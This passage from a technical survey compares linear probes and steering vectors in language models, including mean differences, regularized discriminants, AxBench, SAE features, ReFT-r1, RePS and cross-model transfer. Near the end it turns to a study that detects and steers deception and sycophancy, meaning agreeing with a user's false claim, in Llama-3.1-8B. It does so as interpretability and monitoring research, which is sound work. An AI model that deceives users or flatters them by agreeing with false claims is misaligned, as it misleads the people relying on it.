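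A common workaround is the pseudoinverse, which ignores the zero-variance directions. The resulting direction is perpendicular to the one at the small-$\lambda$ end of the path whenever the mean difference has a component outside the observed variation. Both are standard ways to compute the discriminant, but with scarce data neither gives the direction that the true covariance would. In data on 37 lung cancer patients and 2,530 genes, Jung found that the pseudoinverse direction scored worse than the mean difference on Fisher's measure of separation. A moderate $\lambda$ reduces the error from scarce data, which is probably why detection in the language models peaked near $\tau$ and not at the start of the path.

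### Comparing directions at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker tested instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using a layer slightly before the middle of each. For truthfulness, they applied the probe to TruthfulQA questions, each with a true or false answer. They counted steering as successful if it raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, they applied the probe to the first 120 words of a Yelp review. For steering, they used the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" as the prompt, and measured the log-odds of eight positive words, such as "great", against eight negative ones.

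To steer, they added $a \lVert h \rVert w_\lambda$ to the hidden state $h$, starting at the last token of the prompt. They measured the side effect of each push on a set $N$ of 200 Wikipedia sentences unrelated to either concept:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{x \in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\Vert\, p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big) .$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's probabilities for the next token after sentence $x$, without and with the push. The researchers compared all directions at strengths that gave the same $K$. They set this value to the side effect of a modest push along the mean difference, which was between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats, depending on the model and concept. Matching $K$ avoids the problem with the 2023 experiment on truth, where the scaling rule gave the probe's vector a shorter push.

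For small pushes, $K$ should grow with the square of the strength. Shafran and Geva checked this kind of approximation by pushing hidden states in 64 random directions at 14 strengths, and the predicted KL divergence closely matched the observed one. Sadeghi and Becker could therefore try six strengths per direction and estimate the effect at other values of $K$ by interpolating linearly in $\sqrt{K}$. Suppose the effect is 0.10 at $K = 0.0004$ and 0.25 at $K = 0.0025$. The square roots of these $K$ values are 0.02 and 0.05. A target of $K = 0.0016$ has a square root of 0.04, two thirds of the way between them, so the estimated effect is 0.20.

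The choice of target made little difference to where steering worked best. With the target divided or multiplied by four, the strongest steering direction was still at $3\tau$ or beyond in all six combinations of model and concept. A more serious weakness is that $K$ is measured only on the next token after neutral sentences. Two directions with the same $K$ may disturb the test prompts, or longer generated text, by different amounts.

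### Where the two curves peak

The ranges below include every tested direction within one standard error of the best one.

| Concept | Model | Best AUROC | Detection best at | Steering best at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.960 | $\tau$ to $3\tau$ | $316\tau$ to mean difference |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | $\tau$ | $100\tau$ to $316\tau$ |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | $0.3\tau$ to $\tau$ | $32\tau$ |
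| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.981 | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | $\tau$ | $10\tau$ to $32\tau$ |

The range for truthfulness in LLaMA extends to the mean difference because the mean difference was statistically tied for best in a second, coarser run at the same layer. In the main run, only $316\tau$ was within one standard error of the best score.

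The mean difference itself detected the concepts much less well, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.89. The lowest were in Gemma, at 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Steering Gemma along the mean difference for truthfulness still raised the truthfulness margin by 0.56 nats, compared with 0.33 in LLaMA and 0.60 in Qwen.

For truthfulness, the direction at $\tau$, which is at or near the best probe, had 21% of the mean difference's steering effect in LLaMA, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma. No direction on the path steered clearly better than the mean difference. Choosing $\lambda$ by detection on held-out data, as Gao and colleagues choose the penalty for their logistic probe, would therefore have given a poor steering direction.

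For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, with 0.99 to 1.11 times its effect, but a direction between the two did better than either. Sadeghi and Becker picked the strongest direction on half of the held-out reviews and tested it on the other half, where it beat the mean difference by 31% in LLaMA, 56% in Qwen and 27% in Gemma.

These effects are shifts in likelihood, so they don't show how often the model's answer changed. A rise of 0.60 nats makes the true answer about 1.8 times as likely relative to the best false one, which may not be enough to change the model's answer. The truthfulness directions came from other TruthfulQA questions, so the experiment doesn't show how they would perform on a different dataset.

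### How stable are the peaks?

The sentiment result depends heavily on which texts the directions come from. In the main experiment, Sadeghi and Becker computed them from 120-word excerpts but steered after a short prompt with a fixed ending. When they computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves, the effect of the direction at $\tau$ fell from 76–100% of the mean difference's effect to 22–54%. The advantage of an intermediate direction disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. With matching texts, sentiment looks much more like truthfulness. The shorter texts also lowered the best AUROC by 0.014 to 0.025, so the match between the texts may not be the only cause of these changes.

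Matching the texts for truthfulness by dropping an instruction from the steering prompt produced an exception in Gemma. The mean difference's effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 nats, and the direction at $\tau$ now steered 1.3 times as strongly as the mean difference. Steering still worked best further along the path than detection did, at $3\tau$ to $10\tau$. The best probe can therefore steer better than the mean difference even when the two tasks favor different directions.

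The order of the peaks was much more stable than their exact positions. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment at ten depths in each model, with six points on the path instead of 14. Steering peaked closer to the mean difference than detection did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, although the two ranges overlapped in four of these. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference had no effect and both tasks peaked at $\tau$. These results show that the order doesn't depend on a lucky choice of layer, but they are only weak evidence about other models, because neighboring layers of one model are not independent tests.

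For truthfulness, no direction beat the mean difference at the layers chosen for the main experiment. In the sweep, however, an intermediate direction steered LLaMA 27% more strongly than the mean difference at layer 16 and 57% more strongly at layer 18. The mean difference had a weaker effect at both of these layers than at layer 14.

Finally, the researchers replaced addition with a rotation of the hidden state toward the chosen direction. The rotation reached the target side effect in four of the six combinations. In all four, the best direction for steering was again closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was. For truthfulness, an intermediate direction now beat the mean difference by 73% in LLaMA and 40% in Qwen.

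That advantage may come from the way they measured side effects. Their method rotates a state less, or not at all, if it already points toward the target. As a result, the intermediate directions in these two models could rotate states much more on the test prompts than on the neutral sentences. These directions could therefore produce a larger change on the test prompts for the same side effects on neutral text.

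### Predicting the steering curve

A simple calculation reproduces much of the steering curve. Like the rough calculation for the 2023 experiment on truth, it assumes that the model's answer responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. If $a_\lambda$ and $a_v$ are the strengths at which the two directions reach the target side effect, their steering effects should have the ratio

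$$\frac{\text{effect of } w_\lambda}{\text{effect of } v} \approx \frac{a_\lambda}{a_v} \cos(w_\lambda, v) .$$

Directions at the probe end have a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46. They disturb neutral text less for a given length, so they can be applied 1.3 to 1.5 times as strongly, but this doesn't make up for the low cosine. The table gives the predicted ratio followed by the measured one.

| Concept | Model | $\tau$ | $10\tau$ | $100\tau$ |
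|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.38 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.96 / 1.00 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.33 / 0.25 | 0.79 / 0.80 | 1.11 / 1.12 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.33 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 1.07 | 0.58 / 1.03 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.59 / 0.76 | 0.93 / 1.21 | 1.12 / 1.29 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.63 / 0.79 | 1.03 / 1.42 | 1.19 / 1.51 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.57 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 1.27 | 0.86 / 1.16 |

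Across the 14 directions, the correlation between the predicted and measured curves ranges from 0.91 to 1.00. Both curves equal 1 at the mean difference by construction, so these correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The close match for truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen at $10\tau$ and $100\tau$ is better evidence. At $\tau$, however, the predicted effect for LLaMA is almost twice the measured one, so the rest of the push may work slightly against the intended change.

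The calculation also explains how an intermediate direction can steer better than the mean difference. A cosine can't exceed 1, so a predicted ratio of 1.11 means that the direction at $100\tau$ can push at least 11% harder with the same side effect. Part of the mean difference evidently disturbs other predictions without helping to steer, and a light correction for scatter removes some of that part.

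For sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, the intermediate directions steered more strongly than predicted, so the part of the push perpendicular to the mean difference must have helped too. In Gemma, the prediction was too low throughout. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of Gemma's mean difference that neither detects the concept nor steers. A direction without that component has a low cosine with the mean difference but steers no less strongly. This would also explain why Gemma's mean difference is a poor probe.

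### A third concept with a smaller gap

Sadeghi and Becker also studied whether a model can answer a question. They had each model answer 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset six times, with "I don't know" allowed, and labeled a question "unknown" if none of the six answers was correct. They then steered toward "unknown" and counted how often the model abstained.

Pushing along the mean difference made the models abstain on many unstable errors, which are wrong answers they repeated in at most two of five further attempts. Abstention on these errors rose by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Abstention rose by only 2 to 5 points on wrong answers that the models repeated in at least four of the five attempts.

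The best probe did nearly as well as the mean difference here. On the unstable errors, it raised abstention by 32 points in LLaMA, 28 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. This was the study's only steering test that measured the model's actual answers, and the gap between the best probe and the mean difference was clear in just one of the three models. The best probes for this concept were at $3\tau$ to $32\tau$ for at least part of the data, closer to the mean difference than the truthfulness probes were, which may be why the gap was smaller.

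### Carrying a direction into another model

Two models have different coordinates, so a direction from one means nothing in the other without a translation. Sadeghi and Becker ran the same 12,800 neutral texts through models A and B and fitted a linear map between their hidden states:

$$h_B \approx M_{AB}\, h_A + b_{AB} .$$

They fitted a separate map, $M_{BA}$, in the other direction. Neither fit used any text about truthfulness or sentiment.

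A steering vector is a displacement. If A's state moves by $d$, the translated state moves by $M_{AB}\, d$, because the offset $b_{AB}$ is the same before and after and cancels. A probe has to give a score to B's states, so one translates those states back into A and applies the original weights $w$ there:

$$w \cdot (M_{BA}\, h_B + b_{BA}) = (M_{BA}^\top w) \cdot h_B + \text{constant} .$$

The new probe is therefore $M_{BA}^\top w$, which uses the map in the opposite direction, transposed.

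The change of units described earlier is a simple case of these two rules, since it lengthens a displacement's entry and shrinks a probe's weight. The two rules agree only when the map rotates without stretching.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) had already used both rules between models of the same family in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. A probe transferred from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. The steering results varied by language. A German vector from Gemma-2-2B made Gemma-2-9B respond in German to 83% of prompts, close to the 85% for the larger model's own vector, but the transferred Greek vector worked on only 4% of prompts, compared with 87% for the larger model's own. They tested probes and steering vectors on different pairs of models, so their results don't show which of the two transfers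 better. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also maps mean differences from small models to large ones, but its formula adds the offset, which should cancel when one mean is subtracted from the other.

Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes and mean differences between all three of their models, in twelve combinations of source, target and concept. For each transferred probe, they measured the share it kept of the above-chance AUROC (AUROC minus 0.5) of the target's own probe. If the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96 and the transferred one has 0.89, the share is $0.39/0.46$, or 85%. For each transferred mean difference, they measured the share it kept of the steering effect of the target's own mean difference. The steering share was lower than the probe share in 11 of the 12 cases. For "unknown", probes kept 89% to 96% and mean differences kept 30% to 79%. For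 the other concept, the ranges were 81% to 91% and 44% to 93%.

The two percentages are hard to compare, because AUROC changes little near its maximum even when the classes move much closer together. When the researchers measured the distance between the classes in standard deviations, carried probes kept 65% to 79% of it, and steering did worse in nine of the 12 cases. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts much less well than neutral text, which may explain part of the loss in steering. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

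The evidence that probes and displacements need different rules is stronger. When Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness was carried into LLaMA and Qwen by the rule for displacements, it had 62% of the effect of LLaMA's own mean difference and 69% of the effect of Qwen's. Carried by the rule for probes, it pushed both models slightly the wrong way. Probes carried into Gemma by the rule for displacements did just as badly. They kept at most 17% of the above-chance AUROC, and one ranked examples slightly worse than chance.

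## Do detection and steering rank methods differently across hundreds of concepts?

Sadeghi and Becker studied three concepts and the 2023 experiments covered only truth, so the gap between detection and steering could be specific to those concepts. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both tasks on 500 concepts at each of four layers. The methods ranked differently on the two tasks, and much of the disagreement came from the linear probe, which detected concepts as well as the mean difference did but scored less than half as high on steering.

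### How AxBench scores a method

The benchmark covers layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, two chat models from Google. Each concept is a short description, such as references to JSON objects in programming. For each concept, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses to instructions, working the concept into each response. The negative examples are another 72 responses, which Gemma wrote to ordinary instructions.

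The detection test uses about 72 new texts per concept. Some are hard negatives, which contain a word related to the concept but use it in another sense. For a concept about river banks, a hard negative could be a text about a bank that lends money. Each method scores every token. The researchers then combine the token scores into one score per text and calculate the AUROC.

In the steering test, Gemma answers ten everyday instructions per concept while the researchers add the vector. GPT-4o-mini then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($c$), how well it follows the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it is ($f$). The final score is the harmonic mean,

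$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f} ,$$

which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used the same scoring and published some of their steered answers. When they steered Gemma-2-9B toward alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, it answered correctly and then warned about excessive drinking. The ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. When they steered it toward China and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, it recommended Beijing. That answer scored 0 because it ignored the instruction.

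Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and reported its score on the other five. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
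| SAE, feature chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

Prompting uses no direction. For detection, GPT-4o-mini reads the text and rates how strongly the concept is present. For steering, Gemma receives a written instruction to include the concept. Gradient descent adjusts the supervised steering vector until adding it makes the positive responses as probable as possible. PCA takes the main axis of variation in the hidden states of positive examples, and LAT takes the main axis of variation in the differences between random pairs of hidden states. ReFT-r1 and the two SAE methods need a longer explanation, which follows.

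### Equal detection, unequal steering

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.33, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Wu and colleagues don't report this figure, but it can be calculated from the table. With only nine methods, it is weak evidence of a relationship, since about one random ordering in five would give a correlation at least as high.

The correlation also depends heavily on the linear probe, which ranks second in detection and eighth in steering. Among the other eight methods, the correlation rises to 0.67. So a method's detection performance does give some information about how well it steers. The methods that detect concepts poorly, such as PCA and LAT, also steer poorly.

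In AxBench, the probe and the mean difference didn't differ significantly in detection, and the probe scored higher in only one of the four settings, layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B (0.942 against 0.921). But the mean difference steered better in all four, with scores 1.6 to 3.1 times as high. Like Marks and Tegmark's result on LLaMA-2-13B, this shows that two directions can detect a concept equally well and steer very differently. It doesn't show that the better detector steers worse.

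Part of the difference may come from the steering strengths that Wu and colleagues tried. They scaled both directions to length one, then multiplied each by its largest score on any text in the detection test and by one of 14 factors. If the probe points away from the directions in which hidden states vary most, its largest score may be smaller, so the same factor would give a weaker push. The 14 factors make up for this only if the probe's best strength is within the range they cover.

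The mean difference's strong detection result is also surprising, because it was well behind the best probe in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. One likely reason is that AxBench's detection test is easy. A classifier that only counts words, without using hidden states, scored 0.914 on it.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so a classifier can do well partly by recognizing which model wrote the text. The hard negatives reduce this problem because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too, but there are few of them. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) used ten of the benchmark's concepts, each with two to eight hard negatives and 36 ordinary ones. Correcting for scatter can't add much when the two classes are this easy to tell apart, so the probe might have come out ahead on a harder test.

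*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the representations of image models, found that two kinds of trained classifier, logistic regression and linear support vector machines, consistently had the highest AUROC for detection. Methods based on simple statistics sometimes detected concepts less well but found more accurate directions in cleaner datasets. The trained classifiers did better in datasets where concepts often occur together, as they do in real photographs.

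### How weak is the mean difference?

The mean difference beats the probe, but its score of 0.239 is low on a scale that goes up to 2, and prompting gets 0.894. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) repeated the test at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and got an average of 0.180, almost the same as AxBench's 0.178. The mean difference scored above zero on only 90 of the 500 concepts, but it averaged a respectable 1.0 on those.

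In the separate ratings, the answers averaged 1.92 for relevance to the instruction but only 0.18 for including the concept, so the model usually answered the question without including the concept. There would probably have been fewer zeros if Gröger and colleagues had tuned the strength for each concept, instead of using one strength for all of them, and had judged more than two answers per concept. Still, although the mean difference outperformed the probe, both methods failed on many concepts.

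### Sparse autoencoders use two vectors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a few active features, out of a dictionary of many thousands. It needs no labels. Each feature has one vector for reading and another for writing, which papers call the encoder and decoder vectors. The reading vector determines how active feature $j$ is,

$$a_j = \sigma(r_j \cdot h + b_j) ,$$

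where $\sigma$ sets the activation to zero if it is below a threshold. The writing vectors then rebuild the hidden state:

$$\hat h = \sum_j a_j\, d_j + \text{constant} .$$

Training minimizes the difference between $\hat h$ and $h$ while keeping most activations at zero. A language model then labels each feature based on the texts that activate it. AxBench's concepts come from these labels.

One detects a concept with an SAE by using a feature's activation, and steers by adding a multiple of the feature's writing vector $d_j$. Jørgensen and Hansen connect this to the distinction between filters and patterns, with the reading vector as the filter and the writing vector as the pattern.

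The SAE feature with the matching label scored 0.695 in detection and 0.165 in steering, below the mean difference in both. If the gap between detection and steering came only from using a filter where one needs a pattern, SAEs should have largely avoided it. The low detection score suggests that many labels describe their features badly, and Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor steering to the bad labels.

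One attempted fix was to choose a different feature for each concept, the one in the dictionary whose activation best separated the 144 training examples, as measured by AUROC. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

There are two plausible reasons why selecting features by AUROC didn't help steering. First, AUROC tests only the reading vector, whereas steering adds the writing vector. Second, with thousands of features and only 144 examples, the top-scoring feature may separate the examples by something other than the concept, such as who wrote them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found a similar problem outside AxBench. Across several steering methods and tasks, choosing the features whose activations correlate best with a behavior didn't give the best steering.

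### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied that the benchmark had used the wrong features. They distinguished input features, which mainly respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which mainly change what the model writes next.

Both of their scores start from the 20 tokens that the logit lens associates with a feature's writing vector. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. To calculate the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature. They then take the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of size $V$, and calculate

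$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p .$$

The output score is the value of this expression with the feature amplified minus its value without amplification. It is close to 1 if amplifying the feature makes one of the feature's own tokens almost certain to come next.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and found that few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores, and features in the last third tended to have high output scores. One feature in Gemma-2-2B had an input score of 0.82 for the word "primary" and an output score near zero. Steering with it had no effect at moderate strengths. At high strengths, it produced "school school school", repeating a word that often follows "primary". Another feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair".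 At the right strength, steering with it produced fluent sentences about a girl's hair.

This supports the idea that what a feature detects can differ from its effect on the model's output. But the input score doesn't measure detection accuracy. The "hair" feature got 0 because the tokens that activate it are not forms of "hair". It could still be excellent at detecting where that word is about to appear.

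They then returned to AxBench's concepts in Gemma-2-9B and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1.

| SAE steering score, Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| As reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing against AxBench's scores. Their own scores before filtering were already higher than AxBench's, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because the model judge is unstable. Compared with their own unfiltered scores, the filter improved steering by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

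The filter also drops from the SAE average any concept whose feature fails the test, while the averages for the mean difference and ReFT-r1 include all 500 concepts. So the result doesn't establish that SAEs steer as well as those methods. It does show that a quick test of a feature's effect on the output can identify features that steer well. Selecting features by AUROC didn't do this, although the comparison isn't exact, because the AUROC selection replaced the feature for each concept instead of dropping concepts.

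### Can good detectors steer after all?

The reply by Jørgensen and Hansen challenges the mismatch more directly, because they chose features mainly for how well those features detect something. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active and tested how well this share predicted each tag. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best-matching pairs of features and tags.

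In Gemma-2-9B, features from several of the forums steered about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but less well than prompting. LoRA adapts a model by training a small set of added weights. When the researchers removed the output-score requirement and relied on detection alone, performance fell only a little. They call this surprising, since a feature that correlates with a topic need not cause the model to write about it.

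Choosing by detection may have worked here and not in AxBench partly because AxBench fixes the concept and takes the best feature available, even if no feature represents that concept well. Jørgensen and Hansen keep only the best matches in a whole forum, so a topic without a good feature drops out. Their topics are also simpler than many of AxBench's concepts, and prompting scored higher on them too.

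Their selection also depended partly on steering, because they tuned its settings by checking how well the chosen features steered at layer 32 on seven of the forums. The method still worked at layer 17, which they left out of this tuning, so the tuning can't explain the whole result. But they couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the same method.

This reply narrows the mismatch, since a feature that matches a simple topic very closely will often steer toward it, at least in Gemma-2-9B. But two equally good detectors can still steer very differently, as the probe and the mean difference do.

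Balasubramanian and Feizi report a smaller comparison in which the same method did better at both detection and steering. For each of ten AxBench concepts, a language-model agent wrote 25 sentences in closely matched pairs, and the direction was the difference between the mean hidden states of the two sides. In Gemma-2-9B, this direction had an AUROC of 0.892 and a steering score of 0.20, compared with 0.704 and 0.02 for the SAE feature with the matching label. But with only two methods, the rankings have an even chance of matching by coincidence. The result is also consistent with AxBench, where the mean difference scores higher than the labeled SAE feature on both tasks.

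### Training one direction for both jobs

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, is meant to close the gap between detection and steering by learning a single unit vector $w$ for both. Training uses the detection score to set the steering strength, in four steps.

1. Score every token's hidden state, replacing negative scores with zero: $a_i = \max(0,\, w \cdot h_i)$.
2. Average the $k$ highest scores in the text. Call the result $m$.
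3. Add $m\,w$ to the hidden state of every token and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Adjust $w$ to minimize

$$-\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid \text{earlier tokens},\ \text{edited states}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \,\notin\, \text{top } k} a_i ,$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of a response that contains the concept.

Suppose a text has four tokens with scores of 0.5, 3, −1 and 5, and $k = 2$. The −1 becomes 0, and the two highest scores average 4, so the method adds $4w$ at every token. The second term of the loss penalizes the remaining 0.5.

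The first term rewards a direction $w$ that makes the concept more likely in the output, as in ordinary steering-vector training. But the push is zero unless some tokens score above zero, so $w$ also has to give high scores to hidden states in texts that contain the concept. The penalty lowers the scores of all the other tokens, which encourages $w$ to respond to only a few relevant ones. At test time, the researchers use the scores for detection and add $w$ at a strength they choose, as with any steering vector.

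ReFT-r1 had an average AUROC of 0.938, statistically tied with the probe and the mean difference, and an average steering score of 0.543, more than twice that of the mean difference. So a single direction can do well at both detection and steering. But ReFT-r1 did less well at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, where its AUROC was 0.869, compared with 0.942 for the probe, and its steering score was 0.401.

ReFT-r1's results also suggest why the mean difference steers so weakly. Unlike the mean difference, ReFT-r1 learns from the later layers, because training sends gradients back through them. On average, this made it much better at steering and only slightly worse at detection.

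### Vectors trained only to steer

The supervised steering vector also learns from the later layers, so it is surprising that it came last in steering, with a score of 0.026. The way the researchers set the strength may partly explain this. The supervised vector was the only learned direction they didn't scale to length one. Its detection scores and its push both grow with its length, and the two are multiplied, so the total push grows with the square of the length. The strengths they tested may have been far from the one they used in training.

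Later work confirms that such vectors can score higher. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a single vector with the same kind of objective, but varied the steering strength during training and searched more thoroughly for good settings. The vector's steering scores averaged 0.65 over AxBench's four layers.

The paper also introduced RePS, an objective that uses pairs of responses, one with the concept and one without. When the vector is added to the hidden states, RePS rewards the model for making the response with the concept more likely than the other. When the vector's direction is removed from the hidden states, it rewards the reverse. RePS raised the average to 0.72, about three times the mean difference's score in AxBench.

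RePS beat prompting at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, by 0.756 to 0.698, but prompting scored higher at the other three layers and in the Gemma-3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters. AxBench's high score for prompting seems reliable, because *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) measured it again on Gemma-2-9B and got 1.079, almost the same as the original 1.075.

These scores change the steering leaderboard considerably, but they don't measure whether the vectors also detect the concepts. The weak correlation in AxBench doesn't depend on the supervised vector's failure either. Leaving that method out only lowers the correlation from 0.33 to 0.29, and the linear probe is still the main exception.

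Gröger and colleagues tested trained vectors on both detection and steering. For each of 500 concepts, they trained one vector per layer of Gemma-2-2B to make the model produce responses containing the concept. They added these vectors at every token and compared them with LoRA.

| Method, Gemma-2-2B | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| One trained vector per layer | 0.571 | 0.867 |
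| LoRA | 0.686 | 0.914 |

The trained vectors scored 0.851 at steering, more than four times the 0.207 scored by the best version of the mean difference, which the researchers added at every layer. But the trained vectors were barely better than chance at detection, with an AUROC of 0.607. Raising the learning rate tenfold increased their steering score to 0.867 and lowered their AUROC to 0.571.

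A vector that makes a model start writing about baseball doesn't have to resemble the change in the model's hidden states after it reads about baseball. Still, training a vector to steer doesn't always make it a poor detector. AxBench's supervised steering vector was also trained only to make the model produce the concept, and it had a detection AUROC of 0.912. The two studies used different training settings and computed detection scores differently, and either could explain much of the difference in their results.

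## When does the mean difference fail to steer better?

The mean difference isolates a concept only if no other feature differs, on average, between the two classes. Otherwise, a classifier's direction can be closer to the concept than the mean difference is.

### A second feature that differs between the classes

Suppose the true statements in a dataset also tend to be more formal than the false ones. Truth changes the first coordinate of the hidden state and formality changes the second, so their directions are at right angles. The averages of the true and false classes differ by 2 on the first coordinate and by 3 on the second. Within each class, the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 9.

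The mean difference is $v = (2, 3)$, so adding it changes formality more than truth. Its cosine with the truth direction is

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2 + 3^2}} \approx 0.55 .$$

The Fisher discriminant divides each coordinate of the mean difference by its variance, which gives $(2/1,\ 3/9) = (2,\ 0.33)$ and a cosine of 0.99 with the truth direction. It detects truth better than the mean difference does, with an AUROC of 0.94 compared with 0.84. It also steers better if the output responds only to truth, since a push along it has about 1.8 times the effect of an equally long push along the mean difference.

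But this depends on formality varying a lot within each class. The formula corrects for scatter without identifying which feature is the concept, so it suppresses a confound that varies a lot within each class and amplifies one that varies little. If formality had a variance of 0.25, the discriminant would be $(2, 12)$ and its cosine with truth would fall to 0.16, far below that of the mean difference.

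In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately confounded concepts with topics. For ten AxBench concepts, they built one training set with a natural mix of topics and another of the same size in which about 90% of the examples came from a single topic. Their basic direction was the average activation for the concept minus the average over all classes. The skewed topics reduced its steering score from 0.565 to 0.306 on AxBench's scale of 0 to 2, and its cosine with the topic direction reached 0.85. Removing the topic component raised the score to 0.583, so the confound accounts for the entire loss.

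That repair requires knowing the topics, but Xenos and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't. It keeps only the part of the direction that lies where the concept's hidden states vary more than those of the other classes, and it scored 0.543 on the skewed data. With ordinary training data, it beat the plain mean difference on AxBench by 75% to 151% in three models. In Gemma-2-9B, the score rose from 0.48 to 0.84, or to 0.70 when the researchers fixed the method's two settings instead of tuning them for each concept. Some of this gain comes from measuring against the average of all classes, which helped on its own. Still, information about scatter can improve a steering vector, as it did for the intermediate sentiment directions that Sadeghi and Becker found.

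### What matched pairs can and can't remove

The usual remedy is to choose examples so that other features have the same average in both classes. If every true statement in the example had a false counterpart of equal formality, the mean difference would be $(2, 0)$. More generally, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) states that the mean difference recovers the concept's direction if the other feature varies independently of the concept in the examples used to compute it, even if the two always occurred together in the model's training data. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds, results improved steadily as the direction moved from the filter toward the pattern.

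The average of the differences within pairs equals the difference between the two class averages, so pairing the same examples differently would give the same vector. Matched pairs help because they give both classes the same mix of subjects and styles.

Neither the mean difference nor logistic regression can remove a feature that always accompanies the label. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes vectors built from a model's successes and failures at recognizing that one sentence contradicts another. The model succeeds by answering "contradiction" and nearly always fails by answering "entailment", so the mean difference largely captures a preference for one answer over the other. Logistic regression wouldn't solve this, because the model's answer separates successes from failures almost perfectly. One remedy is to balance the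 successes and failures across items with different correct answers.

### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

Bajwa and Poesio compared detection and steering in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, awareness that a situation is high-stakes, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. The usual pattern reversed for one of these three behaviors. They computed directions with two estimators, the mean difference and logistic regression. They pooled the tokens in a text by taking the last token, averaging over all tokens, or learning how much weight to give each token (attention pooling, used only with logistic regression).

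The table lists each direction's AUROC on a different kind of data from its training data, then its NIE at a strength of one. The test data were role-playing scenarios for deception, real conversations for high stakes, and arithmetic claims for sycophancy. Bajwa and Poesio did not steer with the last-token directions.

| Direction | Deception | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, last token | 0.669 / – | 0.687 / – | 0.879 / – |
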